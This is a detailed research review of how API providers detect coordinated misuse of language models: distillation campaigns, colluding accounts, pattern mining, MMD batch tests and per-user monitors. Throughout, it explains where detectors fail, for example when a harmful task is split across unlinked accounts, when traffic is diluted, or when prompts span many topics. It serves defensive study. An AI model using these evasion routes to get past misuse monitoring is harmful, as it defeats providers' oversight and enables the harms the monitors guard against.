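However, the provider has to know which accounts belong together. A company's accounts may share a contract or an email domain, but students often sign up separately with private addresses. If the provider recognised both of the earlier groups but only two of the three recent ones, it would count the third group's accounts individually. That would give 22 recent units against two earlier ones, and the false alarm would return. A campaign whose accounts the provider had already linked would also shrink to a single unit, but colluding accounts with no visible connection would still count separately. Counting groups is therefore most useful for removing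 honest organisations that make no effort to hide.

Statistical corrections for known groups can also fail when there are few groups. In simulations by Nugent and Kleinman, one standard method, the likelihood ratio test, gave too many false positives with 20 groups of 50 people, even when the correlation within groups was only 0.01 or 0.02. Comparing the groups' averages kept the false positive rate close to its target.

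If the provider can't identify the groups, it can at least use a probability distribution with a larger variance, but the shape of the distribution also matters. With a standard deviation of 14, a count of 60 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives a count at least that high a probability of 0.02%, which would mean two false alarms among 10,000 patterns instead of 144. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance has a longer upper tail and gives a probability of about 1.4%, practically the same as the calculation with groups.

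Britain's disease surveillance system faces a similar task every week. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested three versions of its algorithm on counts for more than 2,000 infectious organisms. Each version calculates an exceedance score,

(observed count − expected count) / (threshold − expected count),

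and flags a disease if the score is at least 1. The threshold is typically a count that an outbreak-free week should exceed only 0.5% of the time. For the 60-account pattern, a Poisson distribution would put the threshold at 19 and the score at about 5.6. A negative binomial with a variance of 200 would put the threshold at about 78 and the score at 0.7, so the system would not flag it.

The version in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* uses negative binomial thresholds and five years of data. An API provider with four weeks of baseline data can't estimate a pattern's variance nearly as well. In the groups-of-20 example, there is a 13.5% chance that none of the four weeks contains a group.

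The health agency also gives less weight to unusually high weeks in the past, so that old outbreaks don't hide new ones. The original algorithm reduced their weight too much, which Enki and colleagues list among the main reasons for its high false-positive rate. A provider would have the same problem because past campaigns, which it should remove from its baseline, and past homework deadlines, which it should keep, both look like sudden peaks. If it removed the deadlines, the next one would set off an alarm.

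Another remedy is to compare the recent week with whole past weeks, which doesn't require choosing a distribution. Every class and company script stays intact, so the comparison includes the usual amount of benign coordination. Khilar found on public chat logs that this worked where resampling individual accounts failed. However, the method needs many past weeks to produce a low p-value. With 19 past weeks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, because even if nothing has changed, the newest of 20 weeks has a one-in-20 chance of being the highest. To reach 0.000005 for a single pattern, the provider would need almost 200,000 past weeks, or about 3,800 years.

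Comparing new scores with past maxima solves this part of the problem. Each week the provider records the highest score among all its patterns, and it raises an alarm when a new score exceeds every maximum from the past 19 weeks. If the weeks are comparable, a false alarm occurs in 5% of weeks, however many patterns the program searches. The record is only one number a week and contains no customer text, so the provider could keep it for longer than its 30-day logs. The provider would have to start a new record if a new labelling model changed the scores.

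The drawback is a much higher threshold. If 10,000 patterns all arrived in groups of 20, the largest count in a typical week would be 100 accounts, and the largest in 19 weeks would usually be 120. A campaign would have to push a pattern above 120 accounts, compared with 32 when the provider assumed independence. Zhipu's 273 accounts could still stand out if they shared a recognisable pattern, but the fifty colluding accounts in the example would not. Scoring each pattern against its own past variation would help somewhat, because the most erratic patterns would no longer set the threshold for the steady ones, but a new template has no past variation to use.

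Past maxima also stop being reliable when ordinary traffic becomes more coordinated. If many companies start running fleets of identical agents, the largest harmless group next month could easily be bigger than any in the past 19 weeks.

### Coordinated accounts are not necessarily misusing the model

Even with a perfect test showing that 60 accounts were not acting independently, the provider would not know whether they were doing anything wrong. The test would reject independence for a class of students as clearly as for a distillation campaign.

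Khilar proves that, however good its statistical test is, a provider's detection rate cannot be higher than its false-alarm rate divided by how often a harmless group sends requests with the same statistical properties as a campaign's. Suppose such a group appears in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. The provider can then detect the campaign in at most 10% of the weeks in which it is active, because a test that caught it more often would react equally often to the harmless group and exceed the 1% limit. The provider can only do better by finding a feature on which the two differ.

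Social media researchers have met this problem repeatedly. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier to separate ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from legitimate communities. They compared the campaigns with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of accounts. The classifier used the size and shape of networks, not the meaning of messages. These networks connected accounts that, for example, posted the same link or hashtag within a minute of each other.

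When the classifier was tested on future activity from the campaigns and communities it was trained on, 98.5% of its weekly flags were correct. That share fell to 60% on new campaigns and communities when there was one campaign for every three legitimate communities, and to 28% when there was one for every nine. These results imply that the classifier flagged at least a fifth of the unfamiliar legitimate activity. If a provider had one campaign among 1,000 groups of accounts, a detector of similar quality would flag about 200 or more harmless groups for each campaign it found.

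Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. Three coincided with public events, such as Congress reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and Parliament marking Remembrance Sunday. They found no event to explain the other seven, which had fairly little coordinated activity, so a calendar of known events would not have prevented most of these mistakes. The campaigns also differed greatly from one another, and learning to recognise one did not help much in recognising the next. Vargas and colleagues concluded that coordination should be treated as a spectrum, because a forced choice between "campaign" and "not a campaign" would exaggerate the number of accounts involved in disinformation.

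*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination, but still only limited success in telling harmless coordination from harmful. This may be partly because people disagree about which is which. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) gives the examples of activism, boycotts and protests, which some people consider beneficial and others disruptive.

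Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analyzed 4.5 million posts by 1.5 million accounts. They kept only the most similar pairs of accounts and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 members. They then checked the claims in 191 of the posts that these groups had amplified most. Twelve were misleading, and these were concentrated in three of the groups. The other eight groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The check covered only widely amplified posts, so it doesn't prove that those eight groups were harmless. But a platform that had banned all 11 for being coordinated would have removed a good deal of ordinary political and charitable activity. Hostile language was uncorrelated with misleading claims, so it was not a useful way to identify them.

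Elmas and colleagues could identify the troublesome groups by checking whether their public claims were misleading. An API provider can also read any requests it still has, but the text may not show whether a group is misusing the API. An ordinary request becomes part of a distillation campaign because of who receives the answer and what they do with it, and neither is likely to appear in the prompt.

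## What have tests of recent traffic against a baseline found?

Nobody seems to have published a test of emerging pattern mining for finding misuse in a language model's logs. Anthropic's comparison of API tasks three months apart used the simplest form of the method, but only to describe how customers use Claude. The available evidence comes from pattern mining on other kinds of traffic, and from two 2026 papers that compare recent prompts with earlier ones using other methods.

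### Contrast patterns on social media and computer networks

The closest precedent is *Identifying Coordinated Activities on Online Social Networks Using Contrast Pattern Mining* (2024), which compares a suspect period on Twitter with an earlier baseline. Emerging patterns are one type of contrast pattern. The researchers used 8.76 million tweets by 3,613 accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. They added 2.8 million tweets by about 333,000 ordinary users who had used the same popular hashtags. The suspect period was the four months ending in November 2016, and the baseline was the four months ending in May 2015.

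The program treated each tweet as a record whose items included its author, language, time of day, app, hashtags and the author of any retweeted post. It flagged a user when a pattern containing that user's name had grown enough in frequency, for example when one person retweeted the same news outlet on Monday mornings much more often than before.

In the largest test, with 400 of the most active users from each side, the program flagged 86% of the coordinated users, and 86% of its flags were correct. The best rival method, which links users who share retweets, mentions and hashtags, flagged 70% of the coordinated users, and 82% of its flags were correct. On a smaller test set, a version of pattern mining that controls the false discovery rate found 64% of the coordinated users, while the simple thresholds found 82%. That version needed too much memory to run on the largest set.

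A provider's task would be much harder than this test. Most of the coordinated tweets were in Russian and nearly all the others were in English, so a rule that flagged every Russian-language user found 75% of the coordinated users on its own. The test also had as many coordinated users as ordinary ones. The program's results imply that it flagged about 55 of the 400 ordinary users, or 14%. At the same rates, a provider with 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would flag 43 colluders and about 13,800 ordinary accounts.

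The program also analyzes only users active in both windows, so it would miss a campaign that used newly opened accounts. A provider could avoid this by leaving the account name out of the pattern and counting how many accounts match the rest of it, but the experiment did not test that version.

The mining program, EPClose, came from research on network traffic. *Improving Scalability of Contrast Pattern Mining for Network Traffic Using Closed Patterns* (AlipourChavary, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) compared traffic from 15 and 16 July 2007 in a data set from Kyoto, with roughly 120,000 records for each day. EPClose searched for closed patterns with a growth rate of at least 5 and a support of at least 0.1%, or about 124 records. The search took 10 seconds, compared with 500 for an earlier program.

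The researchers then used the data sets' labels to check which traffic the patterns matched. In the Kyoto data, 97% of the patterns matched only attacks or only normal traffic. In two other data sets, which contained emulated traffic, the figures were 78% and 80%. This is encouraging for an investigator, because a pattern that mixes attackers with ordinary users is hard to act on. However, the 97% includes patterns that match only normal traffic, which would be false alarms. AlipourChavary and colleagues didn't report what share of the attacks their patterns covered.

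Researchers have also used contrast patterns to recognise bots. *An approach based on contrast patterns for bot detection* (2018) reports significantly better results than other classifiers on five databases of web logs, and *Contrast Pattern-Based Classification for Bot Detection on Twitter* makes a similar comparison. Both papers emphasise that a person can read a pattern and explain why the program flagged an account. But these classifiers learn from examples already labelled as bots or humans, which a provider looking for a new campaign does not have.

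### Comparing whole batches of prompts

Liu and colleagues test whether a batch of prompts as a whole differs from ordinary traffic. The analyst doesn't have to choose any items, but the result is a single score that doesn't show what has changed.

Their program turns each prompt into an embedding and then uses a kernel, a formula that gives any two embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. For a recent batch X and a baseline batch Y, it calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

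MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y.

If the average similarity between prompts is 0.60 both within and between batches, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. If the recent prompts are unusually alike, with average similarities of 0.70 within X, 0.60 within Y and 0.58 between X and Y, the result is 0.70 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.14.

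To set the threshold, the program compares 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches with each other and takes the 95th percentile of the scores. It then compares each new batch with 20 ordinary batches and averages the 20 results. The program flagged 5.3% of ordinary batches when it used only one comparison, which is about the rate a 95th-percentile threshold implies, and 0.3% when it averaged 20.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack prompts and ordinary prompts, using four published methods for copying a model. The attack prompts included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. MMD detected every batch in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from the attack. It detected 94% of batches when the attack's share was a tenth, and 59% when it was a twentieth (75 of 1,500 prompts). A method that measures each prompt's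 distance from the centre of ordinary traffic detected 71% of the batches in which the attack's share was a twentieth, but it also flagged 14% of the ordinary batches.

Small shares are hard to detect because MMD² depends on the square of the share. A campaign that supplies 5% of the prompts produces 1/400 of the score it would produce alone. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the batch size, so a share 100 times smaller needs a batch about 10,000 times larger. Detecting a campaign with 0.05% of the traffic would therefore take about 15 million prompts. A large provider may well have that many, but over so much traffic, even a slight change in what ordinary customers ask about would probably affect the score more than the campaign would.

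The experiment did not include any such changes, because Liu and colleagues took all the ordinary batches for each test from one fixed collection, such as film reviews, so those batches could differ only by chance. They acknowledge that real traffic drifts, which can make the reference batches or the threshold out of date. Khilar ran an MMD test on successive weeks of real conversations with a target false alarm rate of 1%, and the actual rate was 11.6%.

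### Fifty colluders in real chat logs

Khilar ran the most thorough tests so far on real prompts, using WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The development data contain about a million English messages sent from 98,331 scrambled IP addresses over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar designed and compared detectors on the last 24 of those weeks. He then fixed every setting and ran the chosen detectors once on 17 later weeks that he had not used in the design, from May to the start of September 2024. He also wrote down 184 predictions before the runs and published every outcome, including the 74 predictions that failed.

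Since WildChat contains no known campaigns, Khilar inserted artificial ones. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones. Each colluding account sent as many prompts as a typical account did that week, or about 33 a week each and 1,640 in total. In the main campaign, all the prompts came from MetaMathQA, a set of generated maths problems for training models. Khilar counted a detection only if the detector raised an alarm when the campaign was present and raised none when it was absent.

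Khilar set thresholds on early weeks with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but they produced alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks. The topics people asked about had changed, and some individual users in the later weeks were more extreme than any in the early weeks.

Khilar therefore based his thresholds on whole past weeks, drawing 40 samples of accounts from each. Eight weeks gave 320 scores, and he set the threshold at their 99th percentile. Samples from the same week are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than 320 separate weeks would. For the same reason, when one detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples from 24 weeks, he concluded only that its true false-alarm rate was probably below about 12%.

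### Counting topics

One of Khilar's simplest detectors is the closest to pattern mining. It sorts prompts into topics and raises an alarm if any topic has many more prompts than expected from its recent history. In emerging pattern mining terms, each request is a record, each topic is an item, and every pattern contains one item.

This topic scan only counts prompts. On the untouched weeks, with samples of 64 to 252 accounts, it caught 61% of the MetaMathQA campaigns with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. When Khilar used all 260 to 469 accounts with at least five prompts in a week, the scan caught 84%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 11.3%. On the development weeks, it had caught only 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 12.8%.

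A weekly false-alarm rate of 11.3% would mean about six false alarms a year, which a safety team could handle. The larger problem is that the rate exceeded its 1% target, so the provider would not know how many alarms to expect. Setting the thresholds from the full history instead of the last eight weeks brought false alarms under control but reduced detection to 3%. The results also depended on the embedding model that defined the topics. With a second model, the scan detected 48% of campaigns, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

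Combinations of items might separate misuse from ordinary surges better than single items do. Maths questions often surge before an exam, but a surge from new accounts that use one template should be much rarer. But a search over combinations tests many more patterns, which raises the threshold for all of them. Khilar's data had no tools or billing records, and he did not test templates or timing as features, so his results don't show which effect is larger.

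### Looking for accounts that change in the same direction

Khilar's most reliable detector, hollowed selection, compares accounts with one another. It first summarises how each account's prompts differ from the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic. The result is a vector, which has a direction (what the account asks about unusually often) and a length (how unusual it is). For every pair of accounts a and b, with vectors y_a and y_b, the program then calculates

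R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (length of y_a × length of y_b).

This is 1 if the two accounts differ from ordinary traffic in exactly the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. Because the program divides by the lengths, an account with a slight preference for maths counts as much as one that asks only about maths. The program also sets R_aa, the comparison of each account with itself, to zero. This "hollowing" stops a single account with one strong interest from looking like a group.

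The program chooses a candidate group using the leading eigenvector of this table, which gives large weights to accounts that agree with one another. It then scores how strongly the group's prompts concentrate on a broad subject compared with how often they nearly repeat one another. If the score exceeds the threshold from past weeks, the program raises an alarm and lists the group. The calculation takes about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor for a week of traffic from a few hundred accounts.

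The table shows the share of MetaMathQA campaigns that each detector caught, followed by its false-alarm rate. Khilar compared MMD and the single-account monitors only on the development weeks.

| Detector | Development weeks | Untouched weeks, samples of accounts | Untouched weeks, all active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection | 100%, 0% | 100%, 1.9% | 100%, 0.5% |
| Topic scan | 36%, 12.8% | 61%, 1.5% | 84%, 11.3% |
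| MMD | 60%, 11.6% | not compared | not compared |
| Test of each account separately | at most 1%, 5.3% | not compared | not compared |

Testing each account separately failed because no colluding account was unusual by itself. For example, an account that sends 33 maths questions in a week could belong to a student.

MMD's main weakness was its threshold. It ranked weeks with campaigns above harmless weeks quite well, but a threshold that suited one month did not suit the next. When Khilar chose the threshold with hindsight, so that exactly 1% of harmless cases raised an alarm, MMD caught 58% of the campaigns. A provider can't do this, because it doesn't know which weeks are harmless. MMD also doesn't list any accounts, so an investigator would have to start from the whole batch.

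The lists from Khilar's group detectors were accurate but incomplete. On the development weeks, almost all the accounts an earlier detector listed were colluders, but it found only 12 to 31% of the colluders in the campaign. On the untouched weeks, hollowed selection found about half. A list that size would be enough to start an investigation, but banning only the listed accounts would leave much of the campaign running.

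### An unusual topic is not proof of copying

Khilar originally expected his detectors to recognise the style of machine-generated training data, but his experiments contradicted this. The earlier detector caught campaigns of maths questions written by people 94% of the time and generated ones 79% of the time. It was responding to a group of accounts concentrating on a subject few other people were asking about.

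Many harmless customers do the same thing. For example, a company choosing a model may run a standard test, such as the GSM8K set of school maths problems, from several accounts. On the untouched weeks, hollowed selection raised an alarm every time Khilar inserted a harmless group that ran GSM8K from ten accounts, and 34% of the time when the group used three. The topic scan raised an alarm 46% of the time for both group sizes. An investigator would need other evidence to distinguish these customers from a competitor copying the model.

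Campaigns that cover many subjects are hard to detect from their topics. In one comparison, the earlier detector caught 93% of the maths campaigns and 62% of those that used generated programming tasks, but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a broad collection of instructions. MMD also caught 1% of the Alpaca campaigns. Xiaomi's replayed sessions were similarly varied, so neither detector seems likely to have found them from their topics.

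### The benign-coordination barrier

A threshold has to be high enough that the most coordinated group of ordinary accounts in a week rarely exceeds it. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive harmless group exceeds in 1% of weeks. The provider can detect a campaign only if the campaign's score is higher than the barrier.

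In one test with 1,000 accounts, the group that the earlier detector selected in a typical harmless week scored 1.2, while the 1% threshold was about 3.2. A campaign scoring 2.5 would therefore have gone undetected, even though it was more distinctive than the harmless group in a typical week.

The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared how strongly accounts agreed with one another before and after he shuffled their prompts. In the development weeks, the leading eigenvalue, which measures the strongest shared direction, was 1.14 times as large in the real data as in the shuffled data. In the untouched weeks, it was 2.22 times as large, although the prompts came from the same chat service only months later. A provider would have to measure this ratio repeatedly on its own traffic.

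Khilar's upper limit on the detection rate is the false-alarm rate divided by how often an identical harmless group appears. This limit matters only if such groups are fairly common. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and a matching harmless group appears once in 100 weeks, the limit is 100% and has no effect.

The limit applies to emerging pattern mining as well as to Khilar's detectors, because it doesn't depend on how the program processes the prompts. Items such as account age or payment method might show a difference that the prompts don't. Relays may be hard to detect for the same reason. If a relay's accounts send the same mixture of requests as ordinary accounts, the prompts alone contain no evidence against them. Khilar didn't simulate relays, and an account that carries many people's requests may differ from an ordinary one in practice.

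When the campaign and the harmless groups differ only slightly, waiting can help. The average number of weeks that the best possible test needs is about

ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / K,

where K measures how much evidence one week provides on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a campaign with K = 1 would take between four and five weeks to detect, and one with K = 0.1 would take about 46. This assumes that weekly scores are independent and that the campaign continues unchanged. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic measured over ten or 20 days might have ended before the test produced an alarm.

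### How far the results carry over to a provider

The most serious limitation is that colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, compared with 0.05% in the running example. When he reduced the share to 2.5% or less, he found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

Khilar looked for the reason in artificial populations of up to 10,000 accounts, made by combining accounts from different weeks. As the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the earlier detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Yet when he gave the detector the list of colluding accounts, their score was above the threshold at every size, so it had missed them because it was selecting other groups. A version that examined up to 20 groups found at least 93% of the campaigns, but only with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds that a provider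 could set in practice, its false-alarm rate was at best 5%.

Dividing the traffic into smaller pieces doesn't solve this. Khilar tried splitting a population so that each piece contained one colluder, and every detector failed in all 352 tests. Starting from known members of the campaign worked much better. Given 30% of the colluders, the program could find 96 to 100% of the full group, again with thresholds chosen in hindsight and a known campaign size.

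A low share may be less of an obstacle for emerging pattern mining when the accounts have something very specific in common. A template that nobody used before is noticeable even if it comes from only 50 accounts, whereas a rise in maths questions from those accounts would be hard to detect among the maths questions of 100,000 others. Alibaba's fixed prompt would have been such a feature. None of these experiments tested such a search, so the argument rests only on the statistics of rare patterns.

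Diluted traffic and a contaminated baseline reduced detection in both papers, although hollowed selection handled dilution better than Khilar's other detectors. However, prompts that were harder to detect also tended to be less useful for copying a model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. In Khilar's, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. That figure comes from one model and one maths test, and other models in his experiments already had most of the skill and lost nothing.

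WildChat also identifies accounts only approximately, so people who share an internet connection appear as one account and someone who changes networks appears as several. WildChat users were having conversations, whereas much API traffic comes from software that sends the same kind of request all day. Harmless groups could therefore be much more coordinated in a provider's logs than in Khilar's data, which would raise the barrier.

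Both papers also tested only repeated campaigns, in which all the attack prompts in a test came from the same source. The hollowed selection results in particular depend on the colluding accounts all differing from ordinary traffic in the same direction.

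## Can the method see a task whose parts go to different accounts?

If one account asks only for part A of a task and another asks only for part B, the two can differ from ordinary traffic in different directions. Khilar's program would then be unlikely to group them, even if it were given some of the colluders in advance.

### Fifty accounts and five parts

This example uses the same provider as before, with 100,000 active accounts a week and a four-week baseline. A harmful task has five parts, A to E, and in an ordinary week 200 accounts request each part for legitimate reasons. An operator now requests the parts through 50 accounts, ten for each part.

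| Pattern | Baseline records, four weeks | Recent records | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, and likewise {B}, {C}, {D} and {E} | 800 | 210 | 1.05 |
| {A,B,C,D,E} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each part's weekly count rises from 200 to 210, a growth rate of 1.05, which is far below any threshold an analyst would choose. If accounts act independently, a count of 200 has a standard deviation of about 14, so an increase of ten accounts is only 0.7 standard deviations. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.28.

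Fifty colluding accounts were easy to detect when they shared a pattern that only ten ordinary accounts had. Here, fifty accounts are split among five patterns, each 20 times as common among ordinary accounts.

Adding the five counts helps a little. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,050, which has a p-value of about 0.08. But the analyst would have to know which five counts to add. If the log has 1,000 topics, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them.

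The combination {A,B,C,D,E} would reveal the task, but no account has it because each colluding account has only one part. If ordinary customers' interests are unrelated, a given pair of parts appears in the same account about 0.4 times a week, and all five practically never do. The full combination has zero support in both windows, so a lower minimum support or a faster algorithm makes no difference. Recording the order of events doesn't help either, since the steps of the procedure are in different records.

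The method could detect the task if the operator repeated it across enough accounts. With a correction for 10,000 patterns, part A would become significant at about 276 accounts, so the operator would have to use about 76 accounts for that part, or 380 for the whole task. This assumes that ordinary customers act independently. If they arrive in groups of 20, the standard deviation is 63 instead of 14, and 76 extra accounts would be within normal variation.

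### What if the provider could link the accounts?

If the provider learns that one operator controls all 50 accounts and merges them into one record, that record contains all five parts. No earlier record does, so the combination is a jumping pattern. But it occurs only once, and a new pattern needs at least eight records to pass the test.

The analyst could drop the test and look for records that contain something new. *OCLEP+* (2018), a method for detecting anomalies and intrusions, does this one record at a time. It looks for the record's minimal jumping patterns, which are the smallest combinations in it that appear in no record in the comparison data.

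In the linked record, most pairs of parts will already have occurred in one or two baseline accounts, so most of the minimal new combinations will have three items. But ordinary accounts also have many new combinations of three. If the log has 1,000 topics that are each as common as part A, an average account has two of them in a week, and about a third of accounts have three or more. Almost any set of three will be new, so about 32,000 ordinary accounts would have a combination as novel as the operator's.

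The operator's combination differs from the other 32,000 only because A to E fit together into something harmful, which the counts don't show. The provider has to add that knowledge, for example as a list of dangerous combinations written by experts, and also has to link the accounts' records. One linked record that matches the list is then enough to start an investigation, without a significance test.

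Mining could discover the combination without a list if the provider happened to link the accounts only partially. Suppose the operator carried out the task ten times, with five accounts each time, and the provider linked the accounts within each run but not the runs to each other. The log would then contain ten records with all five parts, which is enough to pass the test. Linking all the accounts would merge the ten records into one and lose the statistical evidence.

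This often fails even when linkage misses only a few accounts. If linkage finds each account with a probability of 80%, it assembles all five parts in only 33% of the runs, or about three of the ten. An analyst with an expert list could accept at least four of the five parts, which would raise the share to 74%.

Linking too many accounts is also a problem. If the provider merges 1,000 unrelated accounts because they share a company network, there is a 48% chance that their ordinary requests include all five parts in a given week. For a group of 100, the chance is 0.02%. A provider looking for combinations across accounts therefore needs small groups linked by good evidence.

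### When the accounts still share something

The requests in a split task sometimes still share text. If the operator's software wraps every request in the same unusual template, all 50 accounts have a new item in common, and the program can detect the template as easily as in a repeated campaign, without any information about the parts. The same is true if all the requests mention a project name that hardly anyone else uses.

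A feature that the colluding accounts share can also help, even if it isn't rare, when the analyst knows which parts matter. Suppose 2% of ordinary accounts are new in any week, and all 50 colluding accounts are new. The pattern "new account that requests part A" would usually appear in four recent records but now appears in 14. The growth rate is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.0009, which is too high for a search over 10,000 patterns but low enough if the analyst tests only a few.

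An expert who knew the five parts belonged together could define one item, "requests any of A to E". The pattern "new account that requests any of A to E" then rises from 20 records a week to 70. Its growth rate is again 3.5, but the p-value falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The provider has detected the campaign without linking any accounts, although it can't tell which 50 of the 70 accounts took part.

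This is probably the most promising use of emerging patterns for detecting split tasks, because the prior knowledge goes into the items and the program does the counting. But if the five parts all belong to one field, a new university course in that field could produce the same pattern.

### Keeping track of one user

Language models recognise split tasks fairly well when they can read all the parts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on conversations in which a user gave an agent a harmful task as a series of three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

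The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the task, typically a span of about ten messages. All the monitors did poorly by that standard. Viewing the parts together therefore makes a split task recognisable, but monitors may still not flag it before it is complete.

When a user spreads the parts of a task over many conversations, the provider has to choose which prompts to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept a buffer for each user of up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user looks harmful. A suspicious prompt from weeks ago stays in the buffer even if the user has sent hundreds of innocuous prompts since,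 whereas a monitor that kept only the latest prompts would have lost it.

The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. Compared with judging each prompt separately, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B. For a smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically on such attacks, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model presumably made better use of the context, so current models would probably gain more.

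AUC doesn't depend on how rare harmful prompts are, but the share of flags that are correct does. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the threshold was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, about 13% of the buffer's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when prompts were judged separately. Even with the buffer, there were roughly seven false flags for each correct one.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps an inventory of the capabilities a user has obtained instead of a selection of prompts. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which of these capabilities the session provided. The program adds those to the user's inventory and flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the capabilities on any list.

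If a user obtains part B on Monday and part D on Thursday, the inventory contains two of the five parts. Obtaining B again or having a harmless session doesn't change the inventory. Magnet ignores the user's stated purpose because anyone can claim a request is for homework, while the model's answer is harder to disguise.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, about half of them harmful. All three used the same language model.

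| What the detector examined | Harmful scenarios it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | about 95% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from looking across sessions. The percentages correspond to catching 75, 121 and 126 of the 168 harmful scenarios, so Magnet caught only five more than the 20-message detector, too few to show that the inventory is generally better. Magnet lost less recall, the share of harmful scenarios caught, when the researchers filled a user's history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

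The same percentages imply that Magnet flagged about six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 harmless accounts would flag about 3,600 of them. The rate for everyday use might be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks.

An inventory that never shrinks also becomes less informative over time. In the running example, an ordinary account has a 0.2% chance of requesting any one part in a week. After a year, about one account in 100,000 would have collected all five parts by chance, but about 830 in 100,000 would have collected three or more. These numbers would be higher for people who work in the relevant field, who have reasons to request several of the parts. A provider could let old entries expire, but it would then miss slow campaigns.

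Magnet resembles a pattern search in which experts have chosen the patterns in advance. It needs no baseline and can act on a single record, as the linked record requires, but it misses any task the experts did not list. Isak and Dressman compare this to virus scanners that recognise only known signatures, and suggest discovering new combinations automatically as future work. They tested only two kinds of harm.

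Both methods assume that the provider can trace every part of a task to one user. In the running example, each of the 50 accounts would have only one of the five parts in its inventory, so neither method would have a basis for flagging it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that an attacker could change accounts. They argue that doing so costs money and may leave traces of its own, but their simulations did not test this.

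### What is possible when nothing links the accounts?

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where accounts cannot be linked. It first shows that the log may not contain enough information to tell whether the accounts are working together. Suppose three unconnected accounts request parts A, B and C, which together complete a task. The accounts could belong to one operator who combines the answers, or to three strangers. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, any detector will make the same decisions in both.

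This limit also applies to better language models, embeddings, clusters, summaries, growth rates and significance tests, because they all rely on the same log. A detector can do better only if the log contains some sign of who combines the answers, or if the provider gets evidence from elsewhere.

A provider can stop some attacks by blocking requests that might belong to them, but it will also refuse honest customers. Suppose that in one attempt at the task, each part has one request from the operator and 200 benign requests. Nothing distinguishes the operator's request for a part from the other 200. To be certain of stopping the task, the provider must block all 201 requests for at least one part, and so refuse 200 honest customers. If it blocks them with a probability of one half, it stops the attack half the time and refuses 100 honest customers on average.

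Sun and colleagues prove that no defender can do better under these conditions. Even for an ideal defender, which recognises every part perfectly and remembers everything, the lowest achievable rate of attack success is

max(0, 1 − B / D),

where B is the expected number of benign requests that the defender blocks. To find D, take the part of each task that has the fewest benign requests, and add up those numbers over all the tasks. The defender should concentrate on that part because the operator needs every part, so stopping the cheapest one is enough.

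In the example, D is 200, and there are 1,000 benign requests for the five parts. A provider willing to block 1% of them could block ten, and the attack would still succeed 95% of the time. The provider could do much more to stop the attack if one part were rare, even without linking accounts. If only 20 honest customers wanted part E, blocking 1% of the 820 benign requests would reduce the attack's success to 59%, and refusing those 20 customers would stop it completely.

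The researchers built 91 cybersecurity programming tasks, with 365 parts in total, that commercial models refuse when asked for them directly. They then produced 11,393 benign requests for the same parts and used automatic tests to check that an answer to each request provided the same function. D is 1,998 here, so stopping every task means blocking 17.54% of the benign requests. If at most 1% may be blocked, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%.

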